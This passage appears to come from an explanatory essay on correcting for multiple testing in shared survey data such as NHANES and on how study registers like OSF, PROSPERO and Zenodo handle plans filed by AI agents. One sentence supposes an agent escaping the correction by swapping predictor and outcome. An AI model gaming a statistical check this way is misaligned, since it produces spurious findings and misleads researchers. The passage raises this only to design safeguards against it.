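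Geneticists correct for multiple testing one trait at a time, and a survey's data holder could do the same by treating all claims about one outcome as a family. This would largely meet Rothman's and Rubin's objections, because studies of gout would not affect the correction for studies of depression. The holder would have to define outcomes by the underlying data, since "depression" and "depressive symptoms" in NHANES papers come from the same questionnaire. It would also have to count tests in which depression is the predictor. Otherwise an agent could escape the correction by swapping predictor and outcome, which Suchak and colleagues warn could generate extra papers.

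For new data, Thompson and colleagues suggest a grace period in which researchers read a description of the dataset and register their plans before its release. The data holder would then know how many tests were planned and could correct for all of them at once. With automated registration, a few users could submit thousands of plans, so the grace period would need a limit on plans or a charge for them.

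### What the registers do now

As of late 2026, three widely used registers, OSF, PROSPERO and AsPredicted, do not appear to have published rules for plans submitted by AI agents. The registers were built for people, and two of them have reported strain.

PROSPERO holds plans for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a health question. According to the University of York's *Number of systematic reviews registered in PROSPERO passes 300,000* (2025), PROSPERO published 359 records in its first year and 6,458 in November 2024 alone. The university announced more automatic processing and a feature that identifies duplicate topics when someone submits a plan. That feature could help with repeated studies like those on NHANES, but it would not catch 59 different hypotheses from one person.

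The Center for Open Science, which runs OSF, has seen a noticeable rise in papers that appear to be AI-generated on its preprint service. It removes spam but does not assess quality, and when it described the problem it had no system for detecting AI content. The center announced in *OSF is Changing* that users would be unable to create new projects from 16 November 2026, because keeping the full service would require raising $4–5 million a year. Preregistration continues, but checking thousands of automated plans would add to the center's costs.

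Zenodo, a repository for papers, data and code, has stricter rules. *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* excludes AI-generated material that has no verifiable basis in research by humans, and does not allow AI tools as authors. A similar ban would suit a study register less well, because agents would still run the studies. Their plans would either be missing from the public count or appear under the names of people who didn't mention the agent.

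A register could instead require each plan to name the agent, the model version and a responsible person. It could also show how many other plans that person has filed on the same data. People could leave out the agent's name, but a data holder that runs agents on its own system would know which plans came from those agents.
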